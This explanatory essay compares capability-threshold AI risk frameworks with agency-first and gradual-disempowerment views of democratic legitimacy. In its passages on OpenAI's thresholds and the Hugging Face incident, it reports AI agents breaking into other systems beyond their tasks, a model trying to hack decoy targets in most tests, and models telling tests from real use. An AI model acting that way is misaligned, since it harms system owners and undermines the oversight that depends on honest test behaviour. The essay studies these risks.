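# Preserving human agency and democratic legitimacy as AI grows more capable

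## What the dispute is about and what its terms mean

The agency-first view holds that the central problem raised by advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is preserving human agency and legitimate self-government. On this view, people could lose both even if every AI system worked as its makers intended.

Dean Ball, who leads a small team on long-range questions at the AI company OpenAI, holds a version of this view and writes about it in his own name rather than the company's. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) asked how a free society would have to change to preserve individual rights and agency once AI transforms it, and called concentration of power the largest and most serious category of risk in the long run. People who practise capability-focused risk analysis start instead from what an AI system can do. They test whether it could, for instance, help someone mount a cyberattack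 or design a biological weapon, and ask which severe harms that makes possible. Still others think people should eventually transfer final authority over society to an AI they have good reason to trust, which participants in the debate call a handover.

These positions overlap more than their labels suggest. Ball accepts that a small class of dangers needs collective action, and cites a recent incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks. Much of the disagreement is about which problem would remain after engineers had solved the others.

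### Agency, control and meaning

Human agency is people's capacity, alone or together, to form their own aims and to affect what happens. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study of how people interact with chatbots, similarly defines it as the capacity of an individual or group to act intentionally and reflectively, make choices and influence outcomes.

Individual agency comes in degrees. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) break agency into capacities such as having goals, predicting an action's results, planning, and learning from those results. A person, an animal or a machine can have more or less of each. A patient who follows an AI's advice on treatment may therefore keep some of her agency while losing some. She may still choose the goal, such as living longer or suffering less, but have little idea how the treatment serves it.

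People can also misjudge how much agency they have. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) draws on neuroscience to distinguish feeling in control from actually causing events. According to one prominent theory, people feel that an act was theirs when the brain's prediction of what a movement will do matches what the senses report. This comparison would not reveal whether somebody else had planted the goal behind the movement. It usually takes about a second, so the theory is weak evidence about decisions such as careers or votes, but it is still a good reason not to measure agency by asking people whether they feel free.

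Collective agency is the capacity of people acting together to settle on aims and carry them out, as workers do in a strike or citizens do when they vote out a government. Philosophers dispute whether groups really act. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) recounts Lewis's 1948 objection that only individuals act and answer for their actions, and that talk of a group's agency is at most shorthand for many individual acts. The agency-first view is compatible with this objection, because it requires only that people acting together get results none of them could get alone, and that they can lose this ability while each keeps plenty of freedom in private life. *human empowerment in an ai society* gives the example of nations locked in an endless arms race, where every government makes its own choices but the outcome is one that none of them wanted.

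A voter may similarly keep the vote but lose influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state that lived on taxes on AI profits and collected hardly anything from wages would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Elections could continue and votes could be counted honestly while officials attended to whoever supplied the money. The paper calls people disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and it allows that this could happen even as people grow richer in absolute terms.

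Human control is a narrower idea, meaning people's practical ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system or an institution that relies on one. It doesn't specify which people have that ability. A dictator could have a police force of machines that obey every order and a treasury funded by the output of data centres. Human control of the AI would then be complete, but the country would have no democracy. Ball's worry about concentrated power is largely about this case, since a ruler who needs neither soldiers nor taxpayers has less reason to bargain with anyone.

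A democracy can also survive but lose control of AI. A legitimately elected government may be unable to switch off a system that its hospitals and banks depend on, or even to follow what the system is doing. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five, ten or twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

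Meaning, in this debate, is a person's sense that their life and activities have a purpose and matter to someone. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a future that many people around San Francisco's AI companies consider one of the better outcomes, in which people live comfortably but no longer decide their civilisation's direction. Teslo complains that hardly anyone can explain how these people would remain useful to one another. Someone in that world might have a good house and excellent doctors but no sense of purpose. People can also have a purpose without political power, since many under dictatorships have raised children, practised religions and done work they cared about. A reform that secured everyone's say in government could therefore do nothing to solve the problem of purpose.

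### What makes a government legitimate

A government has democratic legitimacy when it has the right to rule because the people it rules have authorised it and can hold it to account. *Political Legitimacy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses legitimacy as both a descriptive and a normative concept. A sociologist who calls a government legitimate may mean only that its subjects accept it, whereas a philosopher usually means that it is entitled to rule. An AI that persuaded people to accept its rule would be legitimate in the sociologist's sense but might not be in the philosopher's.

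A distinction from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf helps to sort the arguments. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf 1998) starts from the premise that legitimacy must give people a moral duty to obey collective decisions even when they go against what those people want. Scharpf finds two sources for that duty in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people.

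- Input legitimacy comes from participation. Decisions bind because they originate in the authentic preferences of the people, who in obeying the law obey themselves.
- Output legitimacy comes from results. Decisions bind because they serve the common interest and deal with problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot solve.

In Scharpf's account, output legitimacy, or government for the people, requires limits on what a government may do as well as good results. Constitutional rights, independent courts, checks and balances, and the accountability of officials to voters supply those limits. An AI that delivered long lives and rising incomes, but that no court or election could restrain, would therefore lack input legitimacy and meet only part of the output test. If an AI shapes what people want, the preferences they express when they participate may also not be authentic.

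How much weight each kind of legitimacy deserves is an open question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether procedure alone can make democratic decisions legitimate or whether their quality also matters. Scharpf has since written that he would give output legitimacy priority, because solving otherwise insoluble problems is what justifies having rulers. Some of his colleagues had already objected that treating results as equal in importance to participation falsifies the democratic principle. Scharpf's view therefore offers defenders of a handover some support, though less than the phrase "good results" suggests.

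Legitimacy is useful to rulers as well as morally required of them. Scharpf (2013), in *Legitimacy intermediation in the multilevel European polity and its collapse*, observes that governments regularly impose losses on people, and that governing mainly through threats and rewards is oppressive, ineffective and wasteful. A government does better if the people who lose out consent, and it needs more legitimacy when it asks for heavier sacrifices. This gives rulers a practical reason to stay legitimate only while coercion is expensive. Cheap automated enforcement would weaken that reason without changing the moral requirement.

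### Delegating a task and giving up authority

People delegate all the time without losing agency. In Chai and Railton's example of a driverless taxi, the passenger names the destination, and the car works out the manoeuvres and makes split-second decisions to avoid accidents without consulting anyone. The passenger gives up control of the details but still chooses the goal. Similarly, voters in a representative government let legislators act as trustees who use their own judgement, and, as Scharpf notes, periodic elections both establish and withdraw their mandate.

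Delegation becomes surrender when people give up the authority to reverse it. A finance ministry that lets an AI assess tax returns, and can overrule or replace the system, has delegated a task. A country that gave an AI final authority over taxation, with no procedure for taking it back, would have surrendered that authority, even if the AI taxed wisely. A handover would surrender authority over the direction of society as a whole.

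*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) gives a more exact condition for legitimate delegation. An unbroken chain of authorisation must connect governing decisions to the people they represent, and a human authority with public responsibility must be able to revise those decisions. The argument rests on the premise that authorisation is by its structure a relationship between human beings, not on human judgement being better than a machine's, which the paper treats as unresolved. Someone who thinks citizens could authorise an AI directly, say by referendum, would reject this premise but would still have to explain how the citizens could later change their minds.

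Even a correct decision can lack legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) holds that a system's decisions look arbitrary when it cannot give people reasons they can understand. It adds that legitimacy also requires an identifiable author and a real chance of reconsideration. A taxpayer who receives the right bill from the ministry's AI, but can find no official able to explain or review it, still has grounds for complaint.

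Castro reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, rejected letting AI govern society and distinguished this from letting an AI complete a particular job from beginning to end, such as designing a cancer drug. The distinction is clear in that example, but it becomes less clear as more tasks are delegated. A finance ministry that has dismissed everyone who knew how to assess a tax return still has the legal right to take the work back, but it has no way to use that right. Whether authority is still revocable therefore depends on staff, skills and costs as well as on the law.

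### Alignment, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers, its users or humanity intend or value. Those groups can want different things. The dictator's obedient police machines, for example, are aligned with their user.

Mitelut and colleagues also argue that an AI tasked with fulfilling people's intentions may change those intentions to make the task easier, leaving people with less say over their own goals. They conclude that designers must make preserving agency a separate and primary objective. They reject the reply that an AI that really served people would respect their agency anyway, because fulfilling whatever people want at the moment does not reliably preserve it. In their simple computer simulations, AI agents able to affect human values could change a simulated person's goals drastically, even when the AI's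 influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. Because simulated learners are very different from people, this result demonstrates a mechanism but provides little evidence of how strong it would be in real life.

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly, for the degree to which any system, including an economy or a state, gives people what they want. In their usage, a society can drift out of alignment even if each AI in it does what its owner asks. Writers who disagree about whether alignment would solve the problem may be disagreeing partly about whose wishes the word covers.

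Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. According to Castro, Amodei warned that AI that builds its successors too autonomously could advance faster than people can control or adapt to it.

### From research papers to a public quarrel

Researchers made the agency-first case before AI companies argued about it in public. In May 2023, Mitelut and colleagues argued that AI aligned with human intentions could still deplete human agency. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues extended the concern to the economy, culture and the state. They gave the name "gradual disempowerment" to people's slow loss of influence as AI replaces their participation.

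Ball opened his team's blog on 20 August 2026. In October he lectured at Harvard against what he called the "silent consensus", a belief within the industry that machines will inevitably replace people as the force driving society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he acknowledged that he could be wrong, and that much of liberalism might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors. Teslo published her essay on handover on 11 November. A week later, Ball turned his lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026).

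The dispute came to involve named companies on 25 November, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic believed humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Amodei denied the same day that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said that legitimate democratic processes should govern the technology. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replied that nobody had voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people. On 5 December Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's own writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic.

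## Judging AI risk by what systems can do

Capability-focused risk analysis starts with a severe harm, such as an epidemic started with an engineered virus, and identifies the abilities a person or a machine would need to cause it. Testers then check whether an AI model has those abilities or could provide them to someone who lacks them. The developer or a regulator sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the model needs stronger safeguards, and decides what those safeguards must achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review commissioned by the British government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also recommends reporting incidents, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Incident reports give developers evidence about harms that their tests missed.

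### One company's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely, and tests for it whenever it deploys a major model, if the danger meets five conditions:

- AI could plausibly cause the harm by a route that OpenAI can describe.
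- Tests can measure the abilities on which the harm depends.
- The harm would be severe in the sense just given.
- Nobody could do the same damage, on the same scale or as cheaply, with the tools of about 2021.
- People would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI tracks three areas on this basis and has set two thresholds in each.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
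| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
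| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping that up for months |

A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs strong protection against misuse before release, and OpenAI must also secure it against theft. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only the security against theft. At Critical, safeguards must already work during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A group of senior staff advises on whether the safeguards are adequate, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

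### What happened when a model crossed the line

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

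The evidence came from increasingly realistic tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did well on these too, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file.

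OpenAI had to guard against malicious users and against its model Astra acting without permission. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to stop the requests Astra doesn't refuse. It also gave both models extremely hard tasks and planted decoy targets nearby, to see whether they would break into surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

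The safeguards delayed OpenAI's work and required more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the company's latest models. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitored. The delay was a response to both the threshold and the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents being tested for dangerous cybersecurity abilities broke into another company's systems. Astra was not involved in that incident.

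OpenAI released Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). It had planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions at first. OpenAI admitted that the limits would also block some legitimate work by people defending their own systems (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

The episode is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does, but weaker evidence that the company applied it strictly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had criticized the document for containing almost nothing about the tests themselves and OpenAI for not yet having worked out how to respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough 25 days after its first warning about Astra, and it made both decisions itself. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety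 cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any major reinforcement-learning run continues, but the company was still writing the rules for them.

### From company promises to legal duties

Such frameworks began as voluntary promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they then served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

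SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026, and gives them 15 days to report a serious incident. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue but cuts the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

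OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower bar than in the company's own framework. But the method is the same. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of ability, and for cyberattacks and biological weapons the upper two repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the company's own framework almost word for word. The document also covers harmful manipulation, which includes election interference, and loss of control, meaning people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

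Anthropic's experience shows why legal duties matter. GovAI recounts that the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic declines to commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. A law that binds every developer removes much of this difficulty, and Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would probably be outside bodies with authority over all the relevant companies.

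But a law that relies on company frameworks can't be more precise than they are. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet say in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company could meet a duty to publish and follow its framework and still leave itself plenty of room for judgement. Auditors could check whether it exercised that judgement honestly, which is an argument for the Illinois approach.

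### The case for starting with capabilities

Capability tests can reveal a danger before it harms anyone. OpenAI's experts watched Astra break out of a browser in a laboratory, and the company could restrict access before release. Weaknesses in political institutions are rarely so clear in advance. A legislature may seem to work well until it tries to resist a president and fails.

Duties tied to tests are also easier to enforce. A regulator can check whether a developer published its framework, ran the tests it described and reported an incident within 72 hours. A duty to preserve human agency would leave far more to officials' interpretation. A government hostile to a particular company, or to the opinions its chatbot expressed, could use that discretion to punish it. People who want to protect self-government therefore have reason to prefer narrow, checkable rules.

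A catastrophe could kill many people and also end self-government. If an engineered virus killed millions, or an attack shut down a country's electricity and payments for weeks, the government would probably rule by emergency powers, and voters might never regain the power they had lost. Preventing such a catastrophe also requires little political agreement. Socialists and libertarians disagree about how a good society would use AI, but both can agree that nobody should be able to make a pandemic virus at home.

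This is a strong argument for preventing catastrophes first. But a society that prevents them may still lose the ability to govern itself, just as a country that avoids invasion may still cease to be a democracy.

### Where the agency-first view looks instead

The agency-first view studies the institutions that use AI and asks what has happened to the people who depend on them.

| | Capability-focused analysis | Agency-first view |
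|---|---|---|
| Unit studied | A model, and the people who might misuse it | An institution, and the people who live under its decisions |
| Cause of harm | A dangerous ability in the hands of a malicious user or a misaligned model | Dependence or concentrated power, even where the AI works as intended |
| Evidence needed | Tests of the model, ideally before release | Evidence of who decides, who can appeal, and whether people could still do the work themselves |
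| Time scale | Often a single incident | Often years, with no obvious moment of loss |
| Remedy | Safeguards on the model, restricted access, a pause in development | Rights of appeal, trained staff, alternatives to the system, checks on whoever commands it |

Some of these differences follow from definitions. If citizens lost all influence over their government but nobody died and incomes rose, the loss would fall outside both OpenAI's definition of severe harm and the 50-death test. A slow harm can still meet OpenAI's fifth condition if nobody can repair it, but an analyst might not be able to establish that a loss of influence was beyond repair until it was too late to prevent it.

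OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how capability thresholds can fit a political risk badly. The first version of its framework set a Critical threshold for a model persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The 2025 revision dropped the category because it did not meet the new criteria, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigned the subject to other policies, including limits on using its tools for political campaigning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that persuasion needs a response from society but objected that this doesn't excuse the developer. The subject has partly returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's framework for legal compliance, but without worked-out tiers. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before it. That is plausible, since the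 danger of an influence campaign depends on who runs it and how many people it reaches, which a test of the model can't measure.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes one path to disaster in which a harmful event spreads because people fail to stop it. Permanent disempowerment can instead happen gradually, as people transfer important decisions to AI, lose agency, and eventually have no realistic way of getting it back. The paper stresses that delegation alone does not prove that this has happened, because people may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Someone who claims that a society is losing its agency must therefore show that people are losing these means of taking back control, not merely that AI makes many decisions.

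A system doesn't need impressive abilities to cause the kind of harm that concerns people who hold the agency-first view. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) examined COMPAS, a statistical tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It predicts reoffending about as well as untrained volunteers do, so no test for dangerous abilities would single it out. Yet defendants cannot inspect the method that contributes to their sentence, because it is a trade secret. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and found that legitimacy and people's practical power to contest decisions were under strain more consistently than the ability to correct a system or withstand a crisis. The ratings are one analyst's judgements, and Rost offers the pattern only as a hypothesis. Rost also thinks ordinary law could repair most of the damage in the COMPAS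 case by forcing disclosure and giving defendants a right to contest the result.

### A benefits office that passes every test

A hypothetical benefits office with 180 caseworkers decides 40,000 disability claims a year and buys an AI system to draft the decisions. The model can't help anyone build a weapon, break into a computer or do AI research, so it correctly passes every dangerous-capability test. It also has no hidden aims and makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers.

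The caseworkers find that the drafts hardly ever need changing, so the office stops replacing those who leave. After six years, nine officials remain, and they approve decisions in batches. The system weighs hundreds of details in each claim and attaches a fluent explanation, but nobody in the office can tell whether the explanation matches the calculation. A woman with a back injury appeals after losing her payments. The official who takes her call has the legal power to overturn the decision but has never assessed a claim. She can only resubmit the case to the system, which produces the same answer.

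If each of the nine learned to decide four claims a day by hand, together they would get through 7,920 claims in a working year of 220 days, about a fifth of the total. Switching the system off would then leave some 32,000 people a year without a decision. Like the finance ministry that dismissed its tax assessors, the office has the formal power to take the work back but not the practical ability.

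The capability testers assessed this model correctly. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control depend on how well a model works alone, deceives people and evades monitoring, and this model does very little of this. The office lost control because of how it used the model. Another office could run the same software, keep a hundred trained caseworkers and remain in control.

An auditor could have detected the problem by testing the office rather than the model. She could pick 100 decisions at random and ask officials to explain each one and decide it again without the system. She could also measure how long a wrongly refused claimant waits for a reversal, and have the office work without AI for one week a year. If she had done this in the second or third year, she would probably have found poor results while the office still had enough experienced caseworkers to train new ones. Agency is harder to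 measure than a system's skill at hacking, but these tests can measure part of it.

A capability-focused analyst could reply that the office is badly run, and that courts and legislators know how to correct bad administration, as they have after real failures of automated welfare systems. On this view, the office doesn't belong in the same category as an engineered plague. The reply is convincing for one office, but less so if the court that hears the appeal, the ministry that would draft the reform and the newspaper that would expose the problem have all come to depend on AI in the same way, because these institutions would have to repair one another.

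### Using both kinds of evidence

A single assessment can cover both loss of control and risks to human autonomy, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* did in February. It treats autonomy as a separate subject and warns that using AI may affect people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. It cites early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. This evidence is mainly about individual rather than collective agency. In July, the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence covered a broader range of subjects, addressing security, democracy and personal autonomy together.

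One of Anthropic's thresholds already includes dependence. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if those systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies and perhaps later in government. Another threshold covers automated research that could rapidly upset the global balance of power. For that stage, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict what their own employees, including the chief executive, can do with the models, a restriction that people worried mainly about concentrated power would also want.

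Neither threshold would apply to the benefits office, where the AI sabotages nothing and there is no threat of global catastrophe. To cover that case, a regulator would have to set a threshold for the institution as well as the model, based on how many public decisions depend on a system and how many of those decisions people could still make without it.

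## Losing influence gradually, without a takeover

A whole society could end up like the benefits office, unable to take its own decisions back, even if nobody planned it and every AI worked properly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen through many ordinary choices, such as a company replacing its accountants or a lonely person confiding in a chatbot, without any AI system seeking power. Their argument has six steps:

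1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
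5. The systems affect one another, so people who lose influence over one find it harder to keep influence over the rest.
6. If the losses continue together, people end up disempowered, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument depends on institutions needing people. A hospital that treats its nurses badly soon has too few of them, so it has a reason to treat them decently whatever the law requires. A state's need for taxpayers and soldiers protects its citizens in the same way. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that civilisation serves human interests mostly because people are useful to it.

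Some readers reject the argument's first step, that institutions serve people well now. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay by a newcomer to the field, questions how anyone knows this. It cites the political scientists Gilens and Page, who examined 1,779 American policy issues and found that the majority generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites. But Kulveit and colleagues need to assume only that institutions serve people better than they would if they did not need people. If the essay is right, people have less influence to lose, but they are also less able to defend what they have.

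### Wages, spending and what the economy makes

People influence the economy both as workers and as buyers. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of income at about 60% and consumer spending at about 70% of the economy. Earlier machines didn't destroy this influence. Barnett points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that average wages rose through two centuries of automation, and that most economists concluded automation creates at least as many opportunities as it destroys. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace workers in every task, could change this. A weaver who lost her job to a loom could look for office work, but she couldn't make a living from it if software did the same work for less than she needed to live on.

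*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) presents a model in which labour's share of income depends on whether any essential tasks still need a person. Output in the model requires physical capital, including robots and computing hardware, and cognitive work, which people or AI can supply. As long as some essential tasks need a person, labour keeps a stable share of income because human work becomes scarce and commands a high price. Once AI can do every essential task, labour's share tends towards zero. The share paid for AI software eventually does too, because hardware then limits growth, and nearly all income goes to the hardware's owners.

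The evidence so far can't settle whether any essential tasks will still require people. Growiec and colleagues describe AI's economic effects to date as disappointing outside narrow uses. They also cite Minniti and colleagues (2025), who found that AI development lowered labour's share of income across European regions. A falling share is consistent with the theory, but labour's share could still level off well above zero.

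Households could become richer while steering a smaller share of production. Suppose, for example, that households spend all their wages, and also receive and spend a quarter of the income from capital. Companies and the government decide how to use the other three quarters.

| | Start | Year 20 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 340 | 980 |
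| Capital income that households spend | 10 | 85 | 245 |
| Total household spending | 70 | 145 | 265 |
| Households' share of output | 70% | 36% | 27% |

After 40 years, households spend almost four times as much as at the start. But a builder deciding between flats and a data centre has much less reason to consider what households want, because companies and the government control most of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, meaning that people have more than before but less say in what happens.

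Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer get what they need. AI companies could bid for the same land, electricity and water as everyone else and push up the price of housing and food. The average in the table also doesn't show how families without capital fare. Total wages have fallen by two-thirds by year 40, so these families may already struggle to get what they need while the economy booms.

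Households' share of spending is an imperfect measure of their influence over the economy. A company usually builds a data centre because it expects to sell something, and if the final customer is a household, that household still has indirect influence. Households lose influence only if a growing part of production never reaches them, for instance because AI-run businesses mostly supply one another.

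The result also depends heavily on assuming that households receive a quarter of capital income. If they received and spent 80% of it starting in year 20, they would direct 83% of output that year, a larger share than at the start. Whether falling wages deprive people of economic influence therefore depends on who owns the capital and who decides how to use the income from it.

### Culture that no longer depends on people

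Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas, customs and stories that spread when people copy them. Until now, people have had to do the copying. A belief that led its followers to stop farming or having children would eventually run out of followers, so culture has mostly stayed within limits that let human communities survive. AI systems can write the stories, choose which ones to promote and pass them to other AI systems, so an idea could spread even if it did people no good.

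People could lose influence over culture without anyone imposing the change, because AI can cheaply produce entertainment tailored to one person and AI companions are available at any hour. In the relative version of cultural disempowerment, people enjoy plenty of art and company but have little effect on which ideas spread. In the absolute version, the culture harms them, for example by promoting an ideology that treats human survival as unimportant.

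In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, Davidson (2025) agrees that culture has depended on people staying productive and alive. But he argues that people with money would still decide what to watch and read, that those who chose badly would visibly suffer, and that others would copy the people who were flourishing.

Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what consumers want, so whoever produces most of it can shape demand as well as supply. He gave the example of right-wing debate in the United States, which is influenced by anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have almost no economic power. Another participant doubted that volume would be decisive, arguing that if groups friendly to humanity funded only 1% of AI-made content, it might still be about as engaging as the other 99%, and people might prefer it. This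 is plausible if people can find that content easily, but much less plausible if the companies that profit from the other 99% also run the feeds.

### When a helpful AI changes what people want

A person could also lose influence gradually to a single AI assistant. People and assistants influence each other, but Mitelut and colleagues observed in 2023 that safety researchers commonly treated human intentions as a fixed standard for judging an AI. An assistant recommends some options and leaves others out, the person chooses from those it recommends, and the assistant learns from that choice what to recommend next. Over many rounds, the person can come to consider a narrower range of options, even if the assistant never lies or applies pressure.

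Their definition of an interaction that preserves agency therefore looks forward. It asks what an action will do to a person's capacity to choose and pursue goals later, separately from how well the action satisfies her now. The AI should incur a penalty for reducing that capacity. In simplified notation, which is not the authors' own, an AI would score an action *a* as

score(*a*) = *R*(*a*) − *λL*(*a*)

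where *R* measures how well the action meets the person's present wishes, *L* is the predicted loss of future agency, and *λ* is the weight given to that loss. Suppose a student asks an AI to choose her university course. Choosing for her scores 10 on *R* and 6 on *L*, while explaining the options scores 8 and 1. An AI that considers only her present wishes makes the choice for her. If *λ* is above 0.4, it explains the options instead.

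*L* is hard to measure. Good teachers change their pupils' goals, so penalizing every such change would treat education as harm. One person's options can also restrict another's, as when a tenant's right to stay limits what a landlord can do with a building. Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating everyone's future agency may require too much computing, and that protecting it could slow AI progress. They also want AI systems to take over more of the evaluation, because people can't foresee the effects of superhuman systems. People would then have to trust an AI's estimate of how much AI was weakening their agency. The definition helps distinguish satisfaction from agency, but engineers could not yet build a reliable safeguard from it.

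Their simpler proposal is to fix a limit in advance on how much an AI can influence someone's values. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, examined a similar limit mathematically, for reliance on advice rather than for values. In his model, a fraction *ε* of a person's behaviour follows the AI's advice, and it changes from one round to the next according to

*ε*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*)*ε*ₜ + *η*(1 − *ε*ₜ)

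where *η* is how strongly the AI's messages build reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. If both stay constant, reliance settles at *η*/(*η* + *δ*). With invented values of 0.05 and 0.01, the person would end up following the advice 83% of the time.

In Oberman's model, as a person relies more on an AI, the outcome she can guarantee by her own choices gets worse or stays the same. Oberman proves that a cap on reliance limits this loss, though it can't undo what the AI has already steered her into. In one example, an AI rewarded for approval does best by simply answering if the conversation lasts fifteen rounds, but by cultivating reliance if it lasts sixteen. The model leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own, so it may make advice look more dangerous than it usually is.

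### How one loss leads to another

People losing economic power might use politics to protect it, for instance by taxing AI profits to support wages. Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies earning those profits to spend some of them on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If the companies succeed, they make more money and can spend more on influence. Voters who rely on AI for work and friendship might also see little reason to object.

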